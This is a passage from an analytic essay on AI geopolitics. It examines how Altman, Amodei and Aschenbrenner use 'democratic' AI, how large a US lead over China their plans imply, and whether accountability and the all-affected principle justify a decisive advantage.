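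He was more forceful at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he told a reporter that concentrating AI power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", according to Metro Vaartha. He said in his speech that some people would accept "effective totalitarianism" in exchange for a cure for cancer, a bargain he rejected, according to Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026). The Standard reports that he also called safeguards urgent and again suggested an international body like the IAEA.

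Altman predicted in the same speech that data centres could contain most of the world's intellectual capacity by 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. If so, a country's position would depend heavily on who controlled the data centres that served it. Altman said that India, the world's largest democracy, could help shape AI and "decide what our future is going to look like". He also said that 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week, according to Business Standard (2026). Using an American company's product does not give India control over what the company builds.

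In April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman wrote a blog post in which he admitted past mistakes. He also compared the AI industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as writing that this dynamic "makes people do crazy things". In J. R. R. Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts even people who take it with good intentions. The comparison is therefore in tension with the 2024 op-ed, in which the danger was that the wrong side would get hold of AI.

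Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman replaced the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI with one between control by a few companies and power spread among people. OpenAI is an obvious candidate to be one of those companies. He wrote that OpenAI would resist that concentration of power and deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny".

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future". He feared that the people most frightened of AI would feel a need to protect the world and trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) called the remark "almost certainly" a veiled reference to Amodei, and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* gave the same reading. Neither article quotes Altman naming him, but the timing makes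 the reading plausible. About a week earlier, Amodei had published a long defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation and risk after an investor repeated second-hand claims about him, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

TechRadar also took Altman to mean that governments should not regulate AI. He did not go that far in the quoted remarks, and he had called for regulation six months earlier. He was complaining about how much liberty people might give up, and to whom.

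### Three meanings of "democratic"

In these texts, "democratic" can mean three things. AI is democratic in origin if companies in a democracy build it, in access if everyone can use it, and in control if the public decides, through elections or another fair process, how companies may build and use it. An AI system can have any one of these qualities without the others.

In the op-ed, Altman expected AI from democracies to spread and authoritarian regimes to keep a close hold on the benefits of theirs. The record since then has not fit this expectation well. Virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, SiliconANGLE reports, while OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed. A developer in Kenya can therefore download a leading Chinese model but not OpenAI's best. Beijing could still end this openness, and a free model does little to protect a Chinese citizen from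 surveillance.

Lehane already faced this difficulty in March 2025, when he complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek was state-subsidised, state-controlled and "freely available". He argued that the Chinese government could force it to hand over user data or manipulate its models. The worry about data is weaker for someone who runs the model on their own computer, but the worry about manipulation is reasonable. Both objections are about who controls the model, and they imply that free access is not enough to make any model democratic, including an American one.

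Perhaps American origin matters because it brings public control. American companies must obey laws made by elected representatives, and courts can enforce those laws. This is the best defence of Altman's use of "democratic", since it rests on a claim about how democracies work rather than on a play on words.

OpenAI's requests weaken that defence. Lehane wanted Congress to override laws passed by elected state legislatures. Congress is elected too, and one national law might be fairer than fifty different ones, but he proposed replacing the state laws with a voluntary scheme. He also asked Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI companies, and his examples of copyright rules that hold AI back came from the European Union and Britain. Elsewhere he listed "layers of laws and bureaucracy" alongside autocratic powers as threats to people's freedom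 to use AI. Some of those laws may be bad, but they are also how the public in a democracy exercises control.

In the essays and speeches, the inference from wide access to public control is doubtful. Someone with unlimited use of ChatGPT has more power to study, write or start a business, but no vote on what the model refuses to do, how OpenAI uses its profits or whether it should train a more dangerous successor. Wide access also doesn't prevent the surveillance that Altman fears, because a government can watch citizens who all have excellent AI assistants. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. Companies rarely hold a vote before they launch a product, but few say that their product could transform society, and fewer promise that the public will make the key decisions about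 it.

Altman wrote in *Our principles* that, "in addition to giving everyone access", key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. He therefore recognises the difference between access and control, but he named no process that would provide control. He came closest in June, when he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They did not say who would run the organisation or whether it could overrule OpenAI.

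Altman's argument therefore shifts between these meanings, most clearly in 2024, when he treated American leadership and open access as a single choice. By 2026 he was distinguishing access from control, but he had detailed plans only for access.

### How Altman's position differs from Amodei's

Altman said less about China in the two statements he signed for OpenAI in 2026. *Our principles* does not mention it, and in June he and Pachocki referred only to "national competition", as a pressure that makes cooperation on safety harder. In an essay that same month, Amodei still wanted to withhold chips from adversaries and contain regimes that kept using AI for repression.

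This does not show that Altman changed his mind about China, and he has not withdrawn his 2024 argument. His essays of February and June 2025 do not name China either, although Lehane's submission from the same period mentions it repeatedly. Much of the difference may come from the audience, since OpenAI stresses China when it wants something from the American government and access when it addresses the public. OpenAI's current goals include giving "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI. This conflicts with Lehane's proposal to bar China from American AI systems, unless OpenAI has dropped that proposal or does not mean "everyone" literally.

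Amodei and Altman differ more clearly on how to prevent abuse. Amodei relies mainly on limits on which countries get chips, what governments may do with AI and which models companies may release. Altman relies more on a society in which many people have powerful AI and can defend themselves with it. In *Our principles*, for example, he wanted companies to use AI quickly to secure critical infrastructure, and society to prepare defences that would work against any new pathogen. He acknowledged that OpenAI might sometimes have to restrict some of its users' freedom to make society more resilient.

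Altman and Amodei are not complete opposites. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute in July over open-weight models. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not for a blanket ban. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that wide access was a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Axios judged that Altman was trying to be on both sides.

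Wide access may also do the least to prevent concentrated power in automated AI research, where Altman's argument most depends on it. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and think such systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI would probably get to use its best research system before the public, and could run many more copies of it than any ordinary customer. Everyone might then have an excellent assistant while the most powerful AI remained inside the company. Altman and Pachocki themselves wrote that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control most of the capability.

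## How large a lead the plans call for

A lead in AI can mean anything from a few weeks' head start to mastery over every rival. Amodei, Altman and their companies rarely say which they want, and their statements run together four aims:

1. Not falling behind. The democracies' AI is good enough that no rival could overpower them. Their rivals may be equally strong or much weaker.
2. A balance of power. Both sides' AI is strong enough that neither could conquer the other or dictate terms to it.
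3. A commanding lead. One side stays well ahead and can bargain from strength, but its rivals can still defend themselves and refuse its demands.
4. A decisive advantage. One side is so far ahead that it could impose its will on all the others, even if they resisted together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a critical essay, quotes his definition, under which the holder has superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", even if it never uses that superiority. According to the same essay, people who favour racing typically don't use the term, so readers must infer from other wording how much superiority a plan would produce.

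### Where the plans fall on this scale

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes two passages from Amodei's September 2026 essay. In one, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than the length of their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. By that standard, democracies need only avoid falling behind. In the other, he wants to keep their lead "as large as possible", which sets no upper limit. The paper's author, Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

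In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It called such a lead "commanding" and expected it to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing. It also rejected the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, so the lead it describes is not a decisive advantage. The upper figure matches the two-year lead over China that Amodei proposed on the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025, when he suggested spending part of that lead on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*.

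In his June essay, Amodei wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. That would be a decisive advantage, because the trailing nation could neither deter the leader nor refuse its terms. Amodei did not propose a three-year lead in that passage. But the top of Anthropic's range is two years, only one year less, and neither he nor Anthropic has said at what point between two and three years the trailing nation would lose the ability to resist.

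Altman has given no figure for the lead in his main statements. In 2024 he wanted the democratic world to "win", and OpenAI later promised to maintain American technology leadership, which could mean any of the aims except a balance. In 2025 he wanted superintelligence not to be too concentrated in any country, which would rule out a decisive advantage but allow a commanding lead.

### Why Amodei doubts that a balance would hold

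In his January essay, Amodei gives several reasons to think a balance of power would not be stable. If it were stable, democracies could protect themselves without being far ahead.

Recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull so far ahead that its rivals could no longer catch up. According to Anthropic's paper, more chips allow more experiments, which uncover methods that get more out of every chip. A lead in compute would then grow into a lead in everything else.

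So far, the measurements show little sign of this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into one index, finds that the best score has risen at a constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies, yet Chinese models are not much further behind than usual. One explanation is that followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies adopt methods already tested by American companies and buy training material months later at a lower price.

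In September, however, Amodei dated the acceleration to "roughly this summer", which is too recent for a two-year trend to show much about it. A company could also keep its best models to itself, leaving rivals less to copy. The evidence therefore counts against a runaway lead so far, but under conditions that the leader could change.

Another of his reasons is that only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI. He is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, but he thinks a country with the world's strongest AI could break into other countries' computers even if the technology favoured neither attack nor defence.

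But a balance of power requires two sides with comparable AI. This argument shows that a democracy must keep up, and it supports getting ahead only if small differences in ability decide the outcome, as they might in cyberattacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a joint British and American study in which Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. The test scores don't show how an attack on a well-defended network would go, but software can be used immediately, whereas a better drone design has to be manufactured first.

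Amodei also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold. Besides citing technical threats to submarines and warning satellites, he suggests that an attacker might bet a democracy wouldn't use its nuclear weapons. A drone swarm could conquer a country without doing anything as terrible as a nuclear strike, so the country's government might hesitate to respond with one. Two governments could also disagree about whether deterrence still worked, which might make war more likely.

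An attacker, however, would need to be almost certain of stopping every missile, since even a few that got through could destroy its largest cities, and it could not rehearse the strike. Amodei admits that deterrence may survive and urges nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen it, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. That is a sensible reason to want protection beyond deterrence, but whether a large lead is the right protection depends on how dangerous the lead itself would be.

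### What a lead in months amounts to

A lead in months is easier to picture when converted into the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months. A lead of *L* months then means that the leading side's AI can complete tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as the other side's can. The figures below are illustrative calculations from that assumption and don't come from any of the plans. They also assume that the trailing side's AI can complete a one-day task.

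| Lead | Factor | What the leader's AI can complete |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | Two days' work |
| 12 months | 8 | Eight days' work |
| 24 months | 64 | About three months' work |
| 36 months | 512 | About two years' work |

The two ends of Anthropic's range would therefore give very different advantages. The advantage from a lead of a given length also depends on the pace of progress. If recursive self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, a 12-month lead would amount to a factor of 64 instead of 8. A government that aimed for a fixed number of months could end up much further ahead than it planned.

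None of these factors measures military power. Developers usually quote task length at a modest level of reliability. Amodei's January essay, for example, cites an assessment by the testing organisation METR that one of Anthropic's models could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. A commander would need higher reliability. Task length also leaves out how many copies of the AI a country can run and how many weapons it can build.

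Military advantage may also come in jumps. An eightfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete would change little unless it let one side locate the other's submarines, in which case it could be decisive.

### The gap in 2026

Measured gaps are well short of Anthropic's target. In a comparison covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a newer Epoch comparison put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware thought the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricted rented chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

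The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result by another method. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that a model succeeds at a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was about equal to that of GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier.

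The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which gave developers less chance to prepare. The gap CAISI found also varied by subject. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private software engineering test GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44.

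This helps explain why others report that China has nearly caught up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of the LiveBench test, on which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. A 3 per cent difference in scores does not show how many months apart the models are, and a single test may miss the skills in which they differ most.

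The true gap may be wider, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead. It also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work.

The compute estimates differ because they count different things. Anthropic's figure for Huawei's output, 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, is a forecast that it attributes to an analysis of the two companies' product plans. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. Anthropic also cites "one study", which it does not name in the text, for the estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares the leading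 companies and includes what the Chinese ones rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, it found that the American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months.

If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months. At that rate, Anthropic's 11-fold advantage would give about 11 months, just below its target range, and a 24-month lead would require more than 150 times the compute. This is again a rough calculation that none of these organisations makes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a higher rate, with ten times the compute giving one to two years. At the lower rate, chip controls and an end to copying might achieve the bottom of Anthropic's range, but the top would require something more, such as recursive self-improvement.

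### From a lead to domination

Bauschard, whose September essay asked what the race is for, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei moves from a Chinese lead to Chinese military domination without giving the steps in between. He therefore asks how the lead would turn into domination, in addition to his questions about its kind, size and duration.

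Different countries could lead in AI models, cyberdefence, robotics, and the use of AI by factories and armed forces. Anthropic partly acknowledges this by treating AI adoption as a separate front from model intelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as staying a year or two behind in models but being the first to use them in robots, drones and missile targeting.

Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. He gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. By this test, a target lead of 12 to 24 months is incomplete until someone says which abilities the lead would bring and whether China could defend against them.

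Amodei's statements about how long the lead would last are hard to reconcile. In a footnote to his January essay, he wrote that denying chips to autocracies could hold them back for no more than a few years, because they would then build their own. But in 2025 he hoped for a "long-lasting" lead, and Anthropic's paper describes one that reinforces itself. These claims are compatible only if democracies use those few years to gain an advantage that no longer depends on chips, which would look much more like a decisive advantage.

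The last question is the hardest for Amodei. Bauschard points out that a better model does not produce a drone army by itself, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment. Amodei expects AI to speed up much of this work, and in 2025 he listed China's industrial base among the reasons to fear parity. But that industrial base complicates any target set in months. If China can turn designs into weapons faster, a 12-month lead would be worth more to China than to the United States. A Chinese lead would then be more dangerous than Bauschard allows, and an American lead would be less decisive than Amodei's comparison with the Marines suggests.

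Bauschard also sees a contradiction in treating AI as powerful enough to override all these material limits while assuming that the United States would still control it. Amodei does warn about losing control of AI, but his case for a lead depends on solving that problem, since a lead in systems that nobody controls would not give any country the power he describes.

### Which aim conflicts with the warning

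A warning against concentrated power is compatible with the goal of not falling behind, because that goal places no limit on how strong anyone else may become. A balance of power fits the warning even better because each side checks the other, although Amodei objects that each could still repress its own people. A decisive advantage, however, is the extreme case of what the warning describes, because no other state can check it.

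Anthropic asks for a commanding lead. To keep that lead from becoming a decisive advantage, it would have to stop growing before rivals lost the ability to defend themselves, and their nuclear deterrents would have to keep working. Amodei's reasons for distrusting a balance of power are also reasons to doubt both conditions. If recursive self-improvement lets a leader pull away, a 12-month American lead would grow. If powerful AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, it can defeat China's as well as America's. On his own premises, a commanding lead could become a decisive advantage even if nobody chose to seek one.

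If those premises are wrong, a commanding lead is less dangerous, but democracies also need it less, because a balance of power would protect them. Amodei could still want a lead for other reasons, such as time to build AI more carefully. He could also accept that the lead might become decisive and argue that such power is tolerable when held by governments that answer to voters and courts.

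## The defence that only unaccountable power is dangerous

Defenders of a democratic lead deny that it contradicts the warning about concentrated power. Whether they are right depends on what the warning forbids. It could express any of three principles:

1. Nobody should hold overwhelming AI power.
2. Nobody should hold overwhelming AI power without being accountable for it.
3. No autocracy should hold overwhelming AI power.

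A total ban on overwhelming power rules out seeking a decisive advantage, no matter how good the holder's elections and courts are. If the warning applies only to unaccountable power, a government may seek such an advantage as long as it still answers to voters and judges. If it applies only to autocracies, any democracy may seek one, and so, oddly, may a private company.

The defence fits Amodei's warning better than Altman's. Amodei cannot be warning only about autocracies, because he counts democracies and AI companies among the possible abusers. But his January essay asks for "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone", which is consistent with the defence. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Altman's 2025 wish that superintelligence not be too concentrated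 in any person, company or country is closer to opposing all concentrated power, since it makes no exception for countries that hold elections.

### The argument and its defenders

The defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI.
2. An autocracy that led in AI could make its rule permanent, because it would no longer need people to enforce it.
3. Democracies have elections, courts and a free press, which can restrain whoever holds power.
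4. No third option will be available in time.
5. A democratic lead is therefore the least dangerous distribution of power.

Defenders conclude only that a democratic lead is better than the other outcomes the world could get, so they can admit that it is dangerous. To answer them, a critic has to name a better outcome that is also achievable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, four months before Amodei proposed the entente. He had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, which fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University. He then founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, so he has a financial interest in AI even though he is outside the frontier companies.

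Aschenbrenner is more open than Amodei about wanting a decisive advantage. He compares it to the advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and would probably let its holder destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Amodei says only that he isn't confident nuclear deterrence would hold. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. A total ban on overwhelming power would rule out his plan, so the plan is acceptable only if American accountability is good enough.

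They also disagree about how China might catch up. Amodei considers chips the most important factor. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to make enough adequate chips within a few years, and worried more that it would steal algorithms and finished models from poorly guarded American companies. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that supports Amodei's view on chips but has no bearing on theft.

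Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, also wants the United States to "remain the dominant superpower", but only if it strengthens oversight of its leaders at the same time. He warns that a country that automates its armed forces and executive branch without better checks "may never be free again". Amodei recommends similar limits but does not make the build-up conditional on them, so Fisher's position is easier to reconcile with the principle about accountability.

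### Whether someone will build it anyway

Amodei argues that powerful AI has a simple recipe of enough data and computation, so if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could make them stop. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a working paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and one between about five companies, or perhaps just two. Neither race would end if one competitor withdrew.

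But the premise is a prediction about what people will choose, and some of the people making the prediction will help make the choice. Amodei also calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. Companies in a few allied countries make the best chips and tools, which suggests that governments could restrict the technology for some years if they agreed to. In January, he used this bottleneck to argue for holding back China and for "a slight moderation" in the pace at home. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Amodei's September proposal to pace development partly addresses that complaint.

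The defence depends on the claim that somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever the United States does. The chip bottleneck makes that less certain than the claim that somebody will build it eventually, which is hard to deny.

### Rule without enforcers

A dictator needs police, soldiers, informers and clerks to enforce his rule, and he may fall if enough of them refuse to obey. Anthropic writes that this dependence has historically limited how far authoritarian rule could reach. AI could gradually remove it by taking over their jobs.

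Amodei describes how a government could use AI to hold on to power. An AI that could break into any computer could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. An AI companion that had known someone for years could gradually change that person's opinions. Armed drones could follow citizens around and suppress any protest. A "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist named after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, could advise the regime. Aschenbrenner adds that a robot army programmed to obey one person would end coups as well as popular revolts, so the ruler would no longer have to fear his own generals.

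Foreign armies have also toppled dictatorships, so it matters whether an autocracy leads in AI. An autocracy with the best AI in the world could be safe from both its own people and other countries. Its ruler would still die eventually, and his death might start a struggle over who controlled the AI, but a ruling party could settle the succession in advance.

There is some evidence of first steps towards rule without enforcers. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where the security services have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. But China is still far from that point, and Aschenbrenner himself notes that its government recruits large numbers of citizens to report on their neighbours.

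An autocracy may not need to lead the AI race to become permanent at home, which is a problem for the defence. To control its citizens, a government needs better AI than they have, but it doesn't need better AI than the Americans have. Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China", and he thinks that denying China chips can delay its progress by a few years at most. An American lead would then do little for Chinese citizens unless the democracies used it to restrain the Chinese government. Amodei accepts this and writes that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but that is a much larger project than staying ahead.

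*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that other countries should judge a state's danger by whether it is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home. By that test, an aggressive democracy is more dangerous than a cautious autocracy. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he replies that the record of similar dictatorships is too bad to take the chance. That is a fair reason for a country to avoid being at China's mercy, but it can do so without gaining the same power over China.

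### What elections and courts add

Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so his case doesn't depend on democracy having better ones. A free society lets people try different ways of living, criticise the results and remove leaders who make mistakes. If AI could lock in a society's direction for a very long time, the ability to correct mistakes would matter more than it ever has.

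Amodei points to legal barriers in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army to enforce the law at home. China has no comparable barriers that could stop its leadership. Amodei knows that elected leaders might get around such barriers, and that possibility would weaken the premise even if the argument about enforcers were sound.

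Mowshowitz has a deeper objection, which applies even if no elected leader abuses power. Democracies have needed their people to run the economy, supply new ideas, fight wars and carry out the government's decisions. This gave ordinary citizens leverage over their rulers, and Mowshowitz thinks it also helps explain why democracies have tended to win. Once AI does this work, citizens lose that leverage in democracies as well as in autocracies. He doubts that redistributing wealth would restore it.

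The argument about enforcers therefore helps the defence by making autocracy more frightening, but harms it by implying that democratic accountability would lose one of its supports. A defender can reply that democracies would enter the period with working courts and newspapers, which could resist while there was still accountability to protect. That is a real advantage, but it depends on institutions that move slowly. Amodei has written that Congress can take several years to act, and that in this time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses.

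### Whether there is a third option

An international agreement is the obvious alternative to a race. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that two governments would sign one only if both took advanced AI seriously, and by then both would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each would have a strong reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

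He compares this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so either would have gained almost nothing by secretly building a few more. If both had promised to keep none, a small hidden stock would have given the cheater enormous power. He expects an AI treaty to be as fragile as a promise to keep no warheads, because a secret project could quickly produce a decisive advantage.

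His reasoning holds only if a lead of a few months is decisive. Measured progress shows no runaway lead so far, and the less a short lead is worth, the less a country gains by cheating on a treaty. But if a lead that short is decisive, a race is also more dangerous than it looks. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, since a country about to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's datacenters. This makes it harder to call a race the least dangerous choice, even if a treaty would be fragile.

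*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. It argues that the United States should strengthen the United Nations so that the UN can regulate AI. But it also describes how hostile Americans have become to international law, which is a reason to doubt that such regulation would come soon.

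Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools, writing, "It really is this simple." But he does not think "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. These views are consistent because a country can withhold chips and still seek an agreement. Amodei has moved some way towards this position. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he saw some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want terrorists to have them. By September he wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments on safety standards more generally.

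So the claim that no third option exists is too strong. A defender could plausibly say instead that no agreement is reliable enough to replace a lead. But that is a reason to pursue both a lead and an agreement, and to keep the lead small enough that the other side could still gain from a deal.

### Repressive blocs in a stable balance

A balance of power might serve as the third option, with no treaty needed. But even if the doubts about its stability are wrong, and several powers with equally good AI can hold one another off indefinitely, the balance would only protect states from one another. Amodei also worries about rival blocs that each repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and those people would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

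This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks dividing power among countries is enough, because a world without a dominant power could still contain a great deal of unaccountable power. But Orwell's three superstates are all tyrannies. In a balance between China and the democracies, people in the democracies would remain free unless their own institutions failed. If those institutions failed, a democratic lead would become a tyranny's lead, which would be worse than a balance. The comparison with Orwell therefore gives no reason to think people in democracies would be better off with a lead than with a balance.

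The people it might help are those living under autocracies, and here Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" and a share of AI's peaceful benefits if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Beijing might well accept, because its government would survive. But the deal would also let it keep its robot police, which is just what Amodei fears from a balance.

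Amodei's plan to contain repressive regimes and weaken them from within at least considers the people trapped under them. But it also gives their rulers a strong reason to fight the coalition's rise, and it requires the democracies to have great power over a country whose people did not choose them.

### A democracy with power over foreigners

The defence is easiest to test in a case where democracy works well. Suppose a country with fair elections, independent courts and a free press gains a decisive advantage in AI. A party wins office by promising to make a poorer country sell its minerals cheaply, and then does so. Newspapers criticise the policy, judges find that it breaks no domestic law, and satisfied voters re-elect the government. Every check has worked, but the people of the poorer country have had no say. There is a precedent in British rule of India, which was governed for decades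 by a parliament that British voters elected and people in India could not vote for.

The accountability principle does not specify whom the holder of power must answer to. The country in this example complies with the warning if a government has to answer only to its own citizens, but fails badly if it has to answer to everyone it controls.

An old idea in political philosophy favours the wider reading. *All-Affected Principle* traces it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the underlying intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, since otherwise they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

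The philosopher Robert Goodin developed a demanding version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates it as the rule that a decision should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. The broad wording matters because, under a narrower rule, nobody could tell who should vote until somebody had decided what to vote on. Goodin concludes that, ideally, everyone would vote on everything in one global democracy.

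The main alternative is to accept the political communities history has produced and ask only whether they govern themselves democratically. Goodin objects that, on this view, nobody could have demanded votes for women, the working classes or African Americans in the name of democracy, because a community that excluded them would have been no less democratic. In *Empowering Affected Interests*, he adds that it once made sense for neighbours to share an electorate because they affected one another most, but that people now often and deeply affect others far away. A country with a decisive advantage in AI could affect everyone on Earth.

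Many philosophers think the principle includes too many people. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* cites Robert Nozick's example of a woman who receives four proposals of marriage. Her choice greatly affects all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that people who use the principle to justify global democracy do not explain well enough what is wrong with being affected. Others would give a say only to people a decision coerces. This narrower rule does not help the defence, because the country in the example does coerce foreigners. Frazer, in *Including the Unaffected*, notes that scholars have made a compelling case that states already coerce people outside their borders, for example through immigration policy.

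Goodin does not expect a world electorate soon. He grants that it may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people's sympathy for others remains so limited. For people who cannot vote, such as future generations, he considers guardians who would represent their interests. A good guardian has to know what those interests are and be willing to act on them even when they conflict with his own. Voters in a dominant country would often not know the interests of distant foreigners, or not be willing to put them ahead of their own. Aschenbrenner's argument from error correction has the same gap, since elections are good at correcting mistakes that hurt voters but much worse at correcting those that hurt people abroad.

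Defenders answer that outsiders can join, since Amodei would admit any country willing to meet the coalition's standards. Britain never offered India anything like that. If the coalition's offer is sincere, the foreigners in the example would gain a say once their government accepted it.

Open membership helps, but it offers least to those who need it most, such as the Chinese people, who Amodei writes "have no voice in the actions of their government". If that government refused to join, they would have no voice in the coalition either, even though the coalition's pressure would also fall on them. A country that joins to avoid containment has not consented very freely. Joining also does not in itself give a government a vote on how the coalition uses its power, and only Amodei's September remark about joint governance suggests that other governments might help make those decisions.

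Defenders can still say that foreigners would have no vote in a Chinese-led order either, and that in a democracy somebody can at least speak up for them. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic lead to an autocratic one, but not to prefer a decisive democratic advantage to a world in which other countries can still say no. Being able to refuse a government's demands is the main protection for people who cannot vote it out. They keep that protection under a commanding lead but lose it under a decisive advantage, so the defence can justify a decisive advantage only if outsiders get a real share in controlling it.

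## Whether a democratic government would misuse the advantage

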